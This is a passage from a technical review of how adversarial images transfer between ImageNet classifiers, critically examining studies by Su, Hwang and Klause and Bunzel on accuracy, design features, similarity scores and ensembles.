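The finding also conflicts with Wu and colleagues' table from the same year, in which the two VGGs are the worst sources of six. Wu's networks include batch normalisation, which the original VGG design lacks, and the perturbations were smaller than any in Su's heatmaps. In the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which used the original design, VGG-16 was at or near the top. Batch normalisation is a plausible cause of the reversal, but no two of these studies differ only in that respect. The VGG effect therefore holds for two networks under four attacks and does not necessarily extend to every VGG network.

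Transfer between families can go mostly one way. Images made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but images made on Inception-v2 did not transfer very well to VGG. This example is more convincing than most because both networks take 224-pixel images and have similar clean accuracies, 71.5% for VGG-16 and 73.9% for Inception-v2. VGG-16 also makes slightly more mistakes on clean images, which would raise the transfer rate from Inception-v2 to VGG-16, the weaker direction.

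Untargeted attacks transferred far better than targeted ones. Among the untargeted attacks, Su and colleagues found that FGSM transferred best, followed by I-FGSM, EAD-L1 and C&W. Raising κ improved the transfer of EAD-L1 and C&W, but not enough to match I-FGSM. Running I-FGSM for more steps reduced its transfer.

### Perturbations almost ten times the usual size

The released code stores pixel values on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, so ε = 0.3 lets each value change by up to 30% of the distance from black to white. In the usual notation this is 76.5/255, or 9.6 times the 8/255 common today. A mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from about 52 to 204. Even the smallest ε in the I-FGSM heatmaps, 0.1, equals 25.5/255, which is more than three times 8/255.

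FGSM changes each pixel value by the full 76.5 levels, unless the value reaches black or white first. I-FGSM changes the images less because its steps can cancel out. If the gradient has the same sign at every step, a pixel value still moves the full 76.5 levels. If the sign is random from step to step, the typical distance is 76.5 divided by the square root of T, the number of steps, which is 24 levels for 10 steps and 11 for 50. Real pixels will fall between these two cases.

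More steps may have reduced transfer because, with a step size of ε/T, a longer attack can leave a smaller total change in the image. The extra steps may also fit the perturbation more closely to details of the source network that other networks lack. The heatmaps cannot separate these explanations, because Su and colleagues fixed the maximum allowed change but not the size of the actual change. Wu and colleagues usually found five steps better than one, but they used a different perturbation budget and different networks.

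The ranking of attacks has the same weakness. FGSM makes the largest changes to the image, I-FGSM makes changes up to the same limit, and EAD-L1 and C&W search for the smallest ones. The attacks therefore rank for transfer in roughly the order of how much they alter the image. A fair ranking would compare them at equal distortion, as Liu and colleagues did for sign and raw-gradient images.

Large perturbations also distort comparisons between targets, because a change of this size damages a photograph whatever its direction and affects some networks more than others. In Liu and colleagues' test with random noise, GoogLeNet made more than twice as many mistakes as ResNet-101, and an FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.3 is roughly three times as large as that noise. Su and colleagues reported no test with random noise of equal size, so the heatmaps do not show how much of a high rate comes from the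 adversarial direction.

Clean errors also raise the values in the columns of weak networks. Both effects make these networks look like easy targets, even if they are no more sensitive to adversarial perturbations than the others. The columns of the two small MobileNets and AlexNet are therefore poor evidence about how accuracy relates to transfer. A comparison among the eleven networks with at least 73.9% accuracy is safer, though cropping and padding still affect it.

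The transfer heatmaps of Su and colleagues include clean errors because they use larger sets of images, which only the source network had to classify correctly. Using only the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly would have removed these errors. Su and colleagues found the same trends on those images, but the figures they gave for this check concern white-box distortion.

These problems affect rows less than columns, because each source is tested on all 17 other networks. They also don't explain the family blocks, since large perturbations or clean errors would raise rates both within and between families, and the near-perfect rates between networks in the same family would not stand out.

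### The accuracy–distortion law

Su and colleagues used a white-box experiment to answer the question in their paper's title, whether more accurate networks are less robust. For each network, they searched for the smallest distortion that produced a random target label. In the I-FGSM version, the released code halves ε after a success and doubles it after a failure, then narrows the gap between the successful and failed values. They also computed CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on the distortion any attack would need. CLEVER takes more computing, so they used 100 images.

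They then fitted the formula

distortion = a + b · ln(1 − accuracy)

where 1 − accuracy is the network's error rate on clean images and b is positive. Because the formula uses a logarithm, every halving of the error rate costs the same amount of distortion. For I-FGSM the fit is a = 0.062 and b = 0.029, so each halving costs 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.020. That is 5 levels out of 255.

AlexNet, at the low end of the accuracy range, has an error rate of 43.1%. Since ln 0.431 is −0.84, the fitted line gives a distortion of 0.038, or 9.6/255. NASNet, at the high end, has an error rate of 17.3%, and ln 0.173 is −1.75, which gives 0.011, or 2.8/255. The fitted distortion for AlexNet is therefore more than three times that for NASNet. Su and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate reduces distortion by roughly 60% of AlexNet's value, which implies about 0.033 for AlexNet, a little below the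 fitted line.

The table below shows the results of the same calculation for all three measures. The distances in the last two rows are scaled by image size, and the last column is the accuracy at which each line reaches zero.

| Measure | a | b | AlexNet | NASNet | Zero at accuracy of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, I-FGSM | 6.2 × 10⁻² | 2.9 × 10⁻² | 3.8 × 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 88% |
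| Euclidean distance, C&W | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 85% |
| CLEVER score | 12.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 93% |

All three lines fall, but by very different amounts. AlexNet's value is about twice NASNet's on CLEVER and about seven times NASNet's on C&W, though rounding in the published coefficients makes NASNet's C&W value very uncertain. Making a classifier mislabel a photograph it gets right always takes some distortion, so the formula must fail somewhere before the accuracies in the last column. It describes networks with accuracies between 57% and 83% and can't safely be extrapolated to more accurate ones.

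The way Su and colleagues chose the networks for the fit is a more serious problem. They used six of the 18: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other network in the set beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness. Along such a frontier, robustness has to fall as accuracy rises, because otherwise one network would beat another on both. The downward slope is therefore partly a result of the selection. The steepness and logarithmic shape come from the data, but the fit has only six points, and two of them are almost the same.

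Networks off the frontier weaken the rule further. MobileNet-0.50 is only slightly more accurate than AlexNet, yet it is one of the most vulnerable networks in the set. AlexNet and ResNet-v2-152 both have about 60 million parameters, but their fitted distortions are 0.038 and 0.018. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size. Contrary to the rule, deeper networks within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families were more accurate and also slightly more robust, as measured by the largest pixel change.

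*On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) cites the 18-network result as support for the general trade-off between accuracy and robustness that its theory predicts. The result supports a weaker claim, that among these networks from 2012 to 2017, the most accurate designs tended to be fooled by smaller white-box perturbations than AlexNet and VGG were.

Rozsa and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with a partly overlapping set of networks, possibly because they used a different attack. They moved each image in a straight line along one gradient until the label changed, whereas Su and colleagues recomputed the gradient at every step. A network whose gradient changes direction quickly will look robust to a straight-line attack, because the initial gradient soon stops being a good direction to follow, but an iterated attack can adjust as the gradient changes. If the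 more accurate networks have such gradients, both sets of measurements could be right.

Su and colleagues also considered whether the similarity of ImageNet's classes could explain their result. An accurate network has to separate very similar classes, and a small change may be enough to move a photograph from one to the next. To limit this effect, they used random and least likely target labels. In WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings that organises ImageNet's classes, 96.6% of the least likely labels were more than five links away from the correct one. The trade-off along the frontier remained, with AlexNet the most robust and NASNet the easiest to fool.

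The captions in the supplement give the same fitted line for I-FGSM in the experiment with least likely labels and the one with the 327 shared images. For the shared images, this line gives AlexNet a larger distortion than in the main experiment, whereas the C&W line gives a smaller one. One caption may have been copied from the other by mistake, so the 327-image coefficients for I-FGSM are best left out of any comparison.

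### Why the law does not predict transfer

The law concerns white-box attacks, which lie on the diagonal of the matrix. It describes the smallest change that fools a network, which the matrices do not record. The diagonal cells of the heatmaps show I-FGSM at ε = 0.3, which fools nearly every network on nearly every image. That budget is about 8 times the fitted distortion for AlexNet and 27 times the one for NASNet.

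In the rough calculation from Liu's gradients, let d be the distance an image must move along the target's gradient before the label changes, and let c be the cosine between that gradient and the perturbation. A perturbation of length D transfers when c × D is at least d.

The accuracy–distortion law covers only d. If accurate networks have a smaller d, they will be easier transfer targets, other things being equal. But their gradients may also line up less well with those of other networks, which would make c smaller and transfer harder. Liu's average cosines were all close to zero, so a small absolute difference in c could cancel a threefold difference in d. Su and colleagues did not measure c or plot column means against accuracy, and clean errors, cropping and large perturbations would have made such a plot hard to interpret.

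### Identifying a hidden network

Su and colleagues suggested that an attacker could use the family pattern to identify the architecture of a classifier they can send images to but cannot see inside. The attacker would make adversarial images on several known architectures, submit them all, and compare the success rates, which form a new column of the matrix. If images made on a DenseNet succeed almost every time and the others do not, the hidden network is probably a DenseNet.

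This takes few queries when the rates differ as much as they do in the I-FGSM heatmap. If images from an unrelated source fool the hidden network 60% of the time, the chance that at least 19 out of 20 succeed is about 1 in 1,900. If images from a related source fool it 99% of the time, that chance is 98%.

The highest rate is not always the right clue, because VGG images fool almost everything. The attacker has to compare each source with its usual performance, as in these invented figures:

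| Source | Usual rate on other families (%) | Rate on the hidden network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 85 | 86 |
| ResNet-v2-101 | 40 | 38 |
| DenseNet-121 | 45 | 82 |

VGG-16 has the highest rate, but it is only one point above its normal level. DenseNet-121 is 37 points above its own, so DenseNet is the better guess. Comparing each rate with its normal level is the same correction as subtracting row means, applied to a single column, and it requires a reference matrix of known networks.

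The method can only identify a family that the attacker has included among the sources. A new design may resemble none of them, or may combine parts of several, as Inception-ResNet-v2 does. The method also cannot distinguish networks of different depths within a family, since transfer between depths is close to 100% in the families where it works best. An unknown service may resize images, and Su and colleagues found that resizing greatly reduced transfer. They did not test the method on a network from outside their set.

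A match may also indicate a shared feature other than architecture. The ResNets in this set share an input size as well as a design, and so do the DenseNets and the VGGs. Networks from one family often share a training recipe too. These features do not vary separately across the eighteen networks, so a match cannot show which one the hidden network shares with its closest source. Hwang and colleagues later examined that question with 69 networks.

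## Sixty-nine networks of similar accuracy

In a 2024 paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision, Hwang and colleagues tried to find out which shared features of related networks make adversarial images transfer between them. They measured transfer between 69 networks of nearly equal accuracy and compared the results with 13 design features of each network. They concluded that the basic type of network and the layers that first process the pixels matter most, and that architecture matters more than training. Their data support the conclusion about the first layers fairly well. The conclusion about training is weaker, because changing only the training recipe removes most of the transfer between two networks with the same architecture.

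### The networks and the attack

All 69 networks have a clean accuracy between 79% and 83%. Hwang and colleagues chose this narrow range so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. They excluded networks trained on extra data or on another network's outputs, and networks whose input images are less than 200 or more than 300 pixels wide.

By their labels, the set contains 39 convolutional networks, 10 transformers, 8 hybrids of the two, 3 MLP-Mixers and 9 networks from automated design searches. Of those 9, 8 are convolutional and one is a transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them with self-attention, in which each patch draws information from other patches. An MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them using fixed weights.

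For each network, Hwang and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 on 5,000 validation images, then tested the resulting adversarial images on the other 68 networks.

They give the PGD step size as a "learning rate" of 0.1, with no unit. If this is a fraction of ε, each step changes a pixel value by 0.8 levels out of 255, and 50 steps could add up to five times ε. If it is a fraction of the whole pixel range, each step is 25.5 levels, about three times ε, and almost every step pushes pixels to the limit. The two step sizes could give different transfer rates.

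Hwang and colleagues resized the adversarial image to fit the target network when two networks took different input sizes. In their component list, 48 networks take 224-pixel images, 18 take 256-pixel images and three take other sizes. Resizing therefore affects 1,064 of the 2,346 pairs, or 45%. Su and colleagues found that resizing weakens adversarial images considerably, so some of these pairs may have low transfer rates for that reason alone.

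### The similarity score

Hwang and colleagues used transfer to measure how similar two networks are. An adversarial image made on network A has crossed A's decision boundary, the border between inputs that A labels correctly and inputs that it mislabels. If network B's boundary is in nearly the same place, the image has probably crossed that too.

Their score, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), combines the transfer rates in both directions:

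SAT(A, B) = log max{ ε_s, 100 × (1 / (2·|X_AB|)) × Σ [ I(A(x_B) ≠ y) + I(B(x_A) ≠ y) ] }

The sum runs over X_AB, the set of images that both networks classify correctly. For an image x with correct label y, x_A is the adversarial version made on A and x_B the version made on B. I(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The small constant ε_s prevents a logarithm of zero when no adversarial image transfers.

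Suppose networks A and B both correctly classify the same 3,600 of the 5,000 images. Adversarial versions of these images made on A fool B in 900 cases (25%), and those made on B fool A in 360 (10%). The average of the two rates is (900 + 360) / (2 × 3,600) = 0.175, or 17.5%. SAT(A, B) is the natural logarithm of this percentage, ln(17.5) = 2.86.

A network compared with itself scores about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, because PGD fools its source network almost every time. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a score gives the rate in percent. Equal differences in score correspond to equal ratios between rates, so a rise from 5% to 10% adds 0.69 to the score, as does a rise from 40% to 80%.

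Sampling error is small. Hwang and colleagues computed the two-way rate between ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T on ten samples of images. With 5,000 images per sample, the standard deviation was 0.77 percentage points, and with 500 it was 1.88.

### Seeds, training recipes and architectures

The average SAT over all 69 networks was 2.73. For context, Hwang and colleagues also compared many copies of two networks, ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-S. Some copies differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Others differed in hyperparameters such as the learning rate, or in the whole training regime, including how the training images were altered and whether the network learned from labels. The rates below are calculated from the published scores.

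| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50: SAT | ResNet-50: rate (%) | ViT-S: SAT | ViT-S: rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 | 69 | 4.21 | 67 |
| Hyperparameters | 4.05 | 57 | 4.22 | 68 |
| Training regime | 3.27 | 26 | 3.44 | 31 |

On the same scale, the average of 2.73 across architectures corresponds to a rate of about 15%.

These rates come from averages of logarithms, so they are lower than ordinary averages unless every pair has the same rate. For example, two pairs with rates of 5% and 45% have scores of 1.61 and 3.81, which average 2.71. That converts back to 15%, while the ordinary average of the two rates is 25%. The ordinary average across the 69 architectures is therefore at least 15% and could be much higher.

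Su and colleagues found near-100% transfer within families, but at a budget almost ten times larger than 8/255. At 8/255, images made on one ResNet-50 fool another ResNet-50 with a different seed only about 69% of the time. Transfer at this budget is probably lower still between networks that differ in depth as well as seed.

Hwang and colleagues concluded that retraining a network changes it less than redesigning it, because the score is lower across architectures (2.73) than across training regimes (3.27 for ResNet-50 and 3.44 for ViT-S). However, as they acknowledged, the average across architectures also includes differences in seed, hyperparameters and, in part, training regime. Only the additional fall can therefore be attributed to architecture. For ResNet-50, the score falls by 0.96 when the training regime changes and by a further 0.54 when the architecture changes too. For ViT-S,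 the two falls are nearly equal, at 0.77 and 0.71.

Neither comparison fully isolates its cause. Two of the 22 ResNet-50s with different training regimes learned from about a billion unlabelled images, while the main set was meant to exclude extra training data, so training regimes may vary more among the 22 than among the 69. Four of the 22 come from the GluonCV library, and at least one of those probably has different first layers from a standard ResNet-50, since the component list shows that ResNet-101-C, the deeper network of the same type, has different first layers from ResNet-101. Some of the fall that looks like an effect of training may therefore come from design. A clean test would train many architectures with one recipe, but a recipe that suits a ResNet may leave a transformer with poor accuracy.

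Studies that compare networks' internal activations instead of attacking them also disagree about how much training matters. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) finds that architecture family is the main predictor of similarity. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that convolutional networks and transformers trained with labels form separate clusters, but networks trained without labels form a single cluster regardless of architecture.

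### How the clustering works

Hwang and colleagues grouped the 69 networks by spectral clustering, a method that finds groups in a table of similarities.

1. Treat the networks as points in a graph and use the SAT score of each pair as the strength of the link between them. Call the table of scores A.
2. Compute the Laplacian matrix L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each network's scores. Hwang and colleagues used a normalised version, which rescales the entries so that networks with high scores everywhere do not dominate.
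3. Find the eigenvectors of L. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per network, that L multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Keep ten eigenvectors, so that each network has ten coordinates.
4. Run K-means on the coordinates. K-means assigns each network to the nearest of ten centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. Hwang and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the best result.

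A small example shows why eigenvectors find groups. Take two families, A1 and A2, and B1 and B2. Related networks have a SAT of 4 (a rate of 55%) and unrelated ones a SAT of 2 (7%). Each network's scores add up to 8, which gives this Laplacian:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| A2 | −4 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| B1 | −2 | −2 | 8 | −4 |
| B2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 8 |

Multiplying L by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives zeros, so that list has an eigenvalue of 0. It does not distinguish the networks because it gives them all the same number. Multiplying L by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (8, 8, −8, −8), so the eigenvalue is 8. This list separates the families by giving related networks the same number and unrelated ones opposite numbers. The lists (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) have an eigenvalue of 12, and each separates two related networks.

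The useful eigenvectors are therefore those with the smallest eigenvalues. Hwang and colleagues write that they kept the ten "largest" eigenvectors of L, which would be the wrong ones in this example. The usual algorithm keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the normalised score table, which are the same as those with the smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. Hwang and colleagues probably did this too, since their clusters make sense.

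K-means always returns the number of clusters the user asks for, whether or not the networks fall into that many groups. Hwang and colleagues set the number to ten. They describe the block pattern in the SAT scores as weak. The sharper blocks in their main figure show distances between the ten coordinates, after the method has separated the groups.

### The ten clusters

Hwang and colleagues labelled each cluster with five keywords, using a formula from text search that favours features common in one cluster and rare in the others. Some keywords are misleading. For example, cluster 9 has the keywords "2D self-attention" and "DW Conv" (depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately), but none of its seven networks has either feature in the component list. The last column of the table below therefore gives shared features from the component list.

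| Cluster | Networks | Examples | What the members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | DeiT-B, ViT-S/16, ConViT-B, gMLP-S | Separate 16×16 patches |
| 2 | 8 | Swin-T, Twins-SVT-S, NesT-T, ConvNeXt-T | Separate patches of 4×4 pixels (one network uses 8×8) |
| 3 | 7 | XCiT-M24, PiT-B, TNT-S, Visformer-S | Self-attention, with overlapping windows at the input |
| 4 | 6 | HaloNet-50, BoTNet-26, GC-ResNeXt-50 | 256-pixel input, three 3×3 convolutions, then pooling |
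| 5 | 6 | SE-HaloNet-33, Halo2BoTNet-50, GC-ResNet-50 | 256-pixel input, three 3×3 convolutions, no pooling |
| 6 | 12 | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50, DPN-107 | Convolutional, with pooling after the first layers (one network has none) |
| 7 | 6 | EfficientNet-B2, MixNet-XL, RegNetY-32 | Design searches, one 3×3 convolution at the input |
| 8 | 6 | NFNet-L0, PoolFormer-M48, ConvMixer-1536/20 | Convolutional, 224-pixel input |
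| 9 | 7 | ViT-B/32, RegNetX-320, HRNet-W32, ResNet-101-C | 224-pixel input |
| 10 | 4 | CSPResNet-50, CSPDarkNet-53, NF-ResNet-50 | Convolutional, 256-pixel input |

Cluster 6 is the classic ResNet family, and 11 of its 12 members start with the same 7×7 convolution. The networks within clusters 8 and 9 have much less in common, and these clusters may contain networks that did not fit anywhere else.

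The first layers of a network, called the stem, turn pixels into features. In 17 of the 69 networks, the stem cuts the image into patches that do not overlap. Fifteen of those 17 make up all of clusters 1 and 2. The two clusters differ in patch size, which separates networks of the same family. ResMLP-S24, with 16×16 patches, is in cluster 1, while ResMLP-B24, with 8×8 patches, is in cluster 2.

Clusters 4 and 5 differ in an even smaller detail. All 12 networks take 256-pixel images and begin with three 3×3 convolutions. In cluster 4 a pooling layer then halves the image, while in cluster 5 the third convolution does. Hwang and colleagues describe both clusters as convolutional networks with self-attention, but three of the 12 have no self-attention. Two of those three, GC-ResNeXt-50 and GC-ResNet-50, are closely related but belong to different clusters.

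Patch stems could affect transfer directly, because the gradient reaches the pixels through the stem. If the stem cuts the image into separate 16×16 patches, the gradient inside every patch is a mixture of the same learned patterns, aligned to the same grid. A network that processes the image on a different grid may respond less to a perturbation built from this gradient. Hwang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

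Input size could also produce clusters without any real similarity. Sixteen of the 18 networks that take 256-pixel images are in clusters 4, 5 and 10, and those clusters contain no networks with other input sizes. Images need no resizing when they pass between two of these networks, but they do when they pass between one of them and a 224-pixel network. If resizing weakens the attack, networks with the same input size will look more alike than they are. Training could also contribute to the clusters, since six of the 12 networks in clusters 4 and 5 are timm's own variants and may share a training recipe.

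### ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/32

ConvNeXt-T is one of two networks that ended up away from others of their own type. It is a convolutional network, but it is in cluster 2 with Swin-T and other transformers. Its designers started from a ResNet and adopted many features of transformers, including 4×4 patches at the input. ConvNeXt-T matches Swin-T on 11 of Hwang and colleagues' 13 features and ResNet-50 on only 8. It differs from Swin-T in its basic type and its use of depthwise convolution.

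All 10 transformers in the set use layer normalisation (a way of rescaling signals within a network) and the activation function GeLU. Of the 39 networks labelled as convolutional, only ConvNeXt-T uses both without batch normalisation. It is therefore the best available test of whether transfer follows a network's basic type or the details that usually accompany that type. Transfer followed the details, but ConvNeXt-T is only one network and resembles Swin-T in many ways, so it is impossible to say which detail was responsible.

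ViT-B/32, a plain transformer with 32×32 patches, is in cluster 9 with the convolutional network RegNetX-320, while ViT-S/16 is in cluster 1. ViT-B/32 matches ViT-S/16 on all of the 13 features except the stem, and matches RegNetX-320 on only six. If the clusters depended on how many features two networks share, ViT-B/32 would be with ViT-S/16.

Patch size may explain this. A 224-pixel image becomes a 7×7 grid with 32×32 patches and a 14×14 grid with 16×16 patches. R26+ViT-S, a hybrid whose full name in timm indicates the same 32-pixel spacing, is also in cluster 9. Training is another possible explanation. Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_base_patch32_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k* describes a version first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of images. If Hwang and colleagues used those weights, the network had extra training data despite their rule against it.

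ViT-B/32 and RegNetX-320 are in the same group, but that does not prove that they fool each other often. K-means can put two networks together because both are far from every other group, and Hwang and colleagues show the scores of individual pairs only as colours in a heatmap.

### Thirteen design features

To find out which features matter most, Hwang and colleagues trained a regression model to predict a pair's SAT score from the differences between the two designs. For each of the 13 features, they recorded a 1 if the two networks differ and a 0 if they don't. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, for instance, would have a 1 for both basic type and depthwise convolution and a 0 for everything else.

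The model was a gradient boosting regressor, which adds up many decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. It had 500 trees, each up to 12 levels deep. The researchers then measured permutation importance by shuffling each feature among the pairs ten times, leaving the other 12 unchanged, and checking how much worse the predictions became. For example, the stem feature is a column of ones and zeros that records whether the two stems differ. If shuffling this column makes the predictions much worse, the model relied heavily on the stem.

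The basic type of network ranked first, followed by the stem, the input size, the normalisation layers, whether the network shrinks its grid of features in stages, and the activation function. Depthwise and grouped convolutions, which reduce computation, ranked near the bottom.

Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that self-attention smooths out fine detail while convolution emphasises it, so the two kinds of network may be sensitive to different patterns of pixel changes. This is a plausible reason for basic type to matter, but the regression cannot confirm it, because basic type is correlated with normalisation, activation function and stem in most of the set. Permutation importance splits importance between correlated features in a way that depends on which ones the trees happened to use. Input size also has the resizing problem, so its third place may partly reflect how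 Hwang and colleagues adapted the images.

The regression's 2,346 pairs come from only 69 networks, so they contain much less information than 2,346 independent pairs would. The description of the method mentions no held-out pairs. Trees up to 12 levels deep can fit accidental patterns in the pairs they are trained on, and importance scores measured on those same pairs would include the accidental patterns.

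The 13 features also leave out depth, width and number of parameters. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and Wide ResNet-50 have identical values for all 13, so the regression treats them as the same network. It therefore can't show whether larger networks are easier or harder to fool.

### Checks with other attacks

Hwang and colleagues repeated the measurement on eight of the networks with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks that needs no manual tuning. Across the 28 pairs, the PGD and AutoAttack scores had a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the ranking of pairs does not depend on PGD alone, though three of the eight networks come from cluster 2 and four of the ten clusters are not represented.

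The ranking was also similar for attacks designed to transfer well, but the rates were much higher. Hwang and colleagues' plot axis for PGD scores runs from 2.0 to 3.4, or roughly 7% to 30%. For the same pairs, the axis runs from 3.7 to 4.2, or about 40% to 67%, for MI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM that adds momentum by carrying over part of each step into the next. For the more elaborate VMI-FGSM, it runs from 4.0 to 4.6, or about 55% to nearly 100%.

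The average of 15% therefore describes these networks under plain PGD, and an attacker using a stronger method could succeed more often. The momentum attacks also reduce the differences between pairs, much as the large perturbations used by Liu and colleagues did, so family patterns will look weaker in a matrix built with momentum attacks.

A third check tested whether a new network could be placed among the 69 with less computation. The full method requires images made on the new network and images made on all the others. Hwang and colleagues used only the images made on the new network, and these one-way scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the two-way scores. They also placed two networks from outside the set this way, a ResNeXt-50 from GluonCV and a version of DeiT-S that had learned from another network. Each joined the cluster that contains its counterpart.

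The 0.82 correlation overstates how closely the two directions agree, because the two-way average includes the one-way rate. If the rates in the two directions vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between one of them and their average is √((1 + ρ)/2). This would be 0.71 even if the two directions were uncorrelated, and a value of 0.82 implies that ρ is about 0.34. The estimate is rough because SAT uses logarithms, but it suggests that how often A's images fool B is only a weak guide to how often B's images fool A.

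### Ensembles and distillation

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether SAT is useful for choosing networks to combine. An ensemble averages the logits of several networks, and it helps most when they make different mistakes. They measured the gain by the error reduction rate:

error reduction rate = 1 − (error of the ensemble) / (average error of its members)

Across all 2,346 ensembles of two networks, the correlation between SAT and this gain was −0.32, so less similar networks tend to gain more from being paired. Hwang and colleagues call the correlation strong, but SAT accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the gain (r² = 0.10).

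Hwang and colleagues then built ensembles of two to five networks and varied how many clusters the members came from. The table shows the error reduction rate they reported for ensembles drawn from a single cluster, from as many clusters as possible, and at random.

| Networks in the ensemble | All from one cluster (%) | All from different clusters (%) | Random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.13 | 7.84 | 7.78 |
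| 3 | 10.17 | 11.20 | 11.11 |
| 4 | 11.70 | 13.00 | 12.90 |
| 5 | 12.58 | 14.11 | 14.01 |

An ensemble of five networks gains about 1.5 points more when its members don't all come from one cluster. This is roughly 0.3 percentage points of accuracy when the members' average error is about 19%. Choosing networks by cluster is at most 0.1 points better than choosing them at random, or about 10 photographs in the validation set of 50,000. The difference is small because two networks picked at random come from the same cluster only 9.5% of the time.

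Hwang and colleagues also clustered the networks by their 13 design features, without using attacks, and this simpler method did about as well. They present SAT as the better method, and it does better, by 14.11% to 14.00%, for ensembles of five networks that each come from a different cluster. But the highest figure for five networks in their appendix table is 14.37%, for ensembles drawn from a single feature-based cluster. With feature-based clustering, drawing from more clusters made ensembles of four or five networks slightly worse, though it helped a little with two or three. This result is hard to explain if shared design features lead to shared mistakes, and they do not discuss it.

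Their other test was about distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the labels that a larger "teacher" predicts. They trained 25 copies of a very small vision transformer, each with a different teacher from the 69. The students were too inaccurate for a fair SAT score, so the test instead used each teacher's similarity to DeiT-S, a larger relative of the student.

| Teachers | Correlation between similarity and student performance | p-value |
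|---|---|---|
| All 25 | −0.32 | 0.12 |
| Transformers | +0.70 | 0.078 |
| All others | −0.51 | 0.030 |

Hwang and colleagues suggest that a similar teacher helps because the student can follow it easily, and that a very different teacher helps because it keeps the student from overfitting the training data. They recommend a very different teacher, partly because the best student had a convolutional one. The evidence is weak. The correlations and p-values imply that only about 7 teachers were transformers and 18 were not. Only one of the three p-values is below 0.05, and it would not remain significant after correcting for three tests. The teachers' accuracy had no measurable effect (correlation 0.05), but their accuracies were all within about three percentage points of each other.

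### What the averages hide

SAT cannot distinguish a good source from an easy target. The invented pair with rates of 25% and 10% scores 2.86, and so would a pair with rates of 34% and 1%, or one with 17.5% in both directions. The lopsided pair of DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 in Wu and colleagues' matrix has an average rate of 37.3% and a SAT of 3.62, which does not show which network was the better source. For the same reason, a network's row mean and column mean are equal in a table of SAT scores.

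Symmetry is a reasonable choice for a similarity measure, but it makes the 69-network matrix much less useful for finding which networks are easy to attack. Hwang and colleagues must have measured the one-way rates to compute SAT, and publishing them would let readers answer questions that they cannot answer from the averages.

The narrow range of accuracy removes a variable that made Su and colleagues' columns hard to interpret, but it also prevents testing whether accurate networks are easier targets in general. It excluded adversarially trained networks too, because Hwang and colleagues knew of none for ImageNet with comparable accuracy.

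Accuracy could still matter within this range. On the line that Su and colleagues fitted for I-FGSM, the distortion needed to fool a network falls from about 4.3/255 at 79% accuracy to 2.7/255 at 83%. If that line held for newer networks, the most accurate of the 69 would be noticeably easier to fool in a white-box attack. Any effect on transfer would be hard to see in SAT, because the score averages both directions. If accurate networks were easier targets but poorer sources, the two effects would partly cancel.

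## Twenty convolutional networks and the attempt to predict transfer from similarity

Hwang and colleagues measured the similarity of two networks by attacking them. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tried to measure similarity without an attack and use it to predict how well adversarial images would transfer. Reliable predictions would let designers estimate how vulnerable a new network is by comparing that network with existing ones.

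A study of 20 convolutional networks found no consistent relationship between similarity and transfer, although a decision tree closely predicted the results of some attacks. The study also reported that large, complex networks are the easiest targets. However, it did not define its success rate, and many of its numbers make more sense if a high rate means that the target resisted the attack.

### Networks and attacks

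The 20 networks all come from torchvision and form 380 ordered pairs. The table lists their accuracy on clean images, taken from PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*. Top-1 accuracy is the clean accuracy used so far, and top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-ranked classes. Klause and Bunzel did not name the weights they used, so the table gives accuracies for the original weights. The last column gives Klause and Bunzel's mean success rate for attacks transferred to each network.

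| Target | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Reported mean success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet-1.1 | 1.2 | 58.2 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| AlexNet | 61.1 | 56.5 | 79.1 | 70.9 |
| VGG-11 | 132.9 | 69.0 | 88.6 | 76.1 |
| VGG-11-BN | 132.9 | 70.4 | 89.8 | 75.5 |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 | 71.6 | 90.4 | 76.4 |
| VGG-16-BN | 138.4 | 73.4 | 91.5 | 77.4 |
| VGG-19 | 143.7 | 72.4 | 90.9 | 77.6 |
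| VGG-19-BN | 143.7 | 74.2 | 91.8 | 78.5 |
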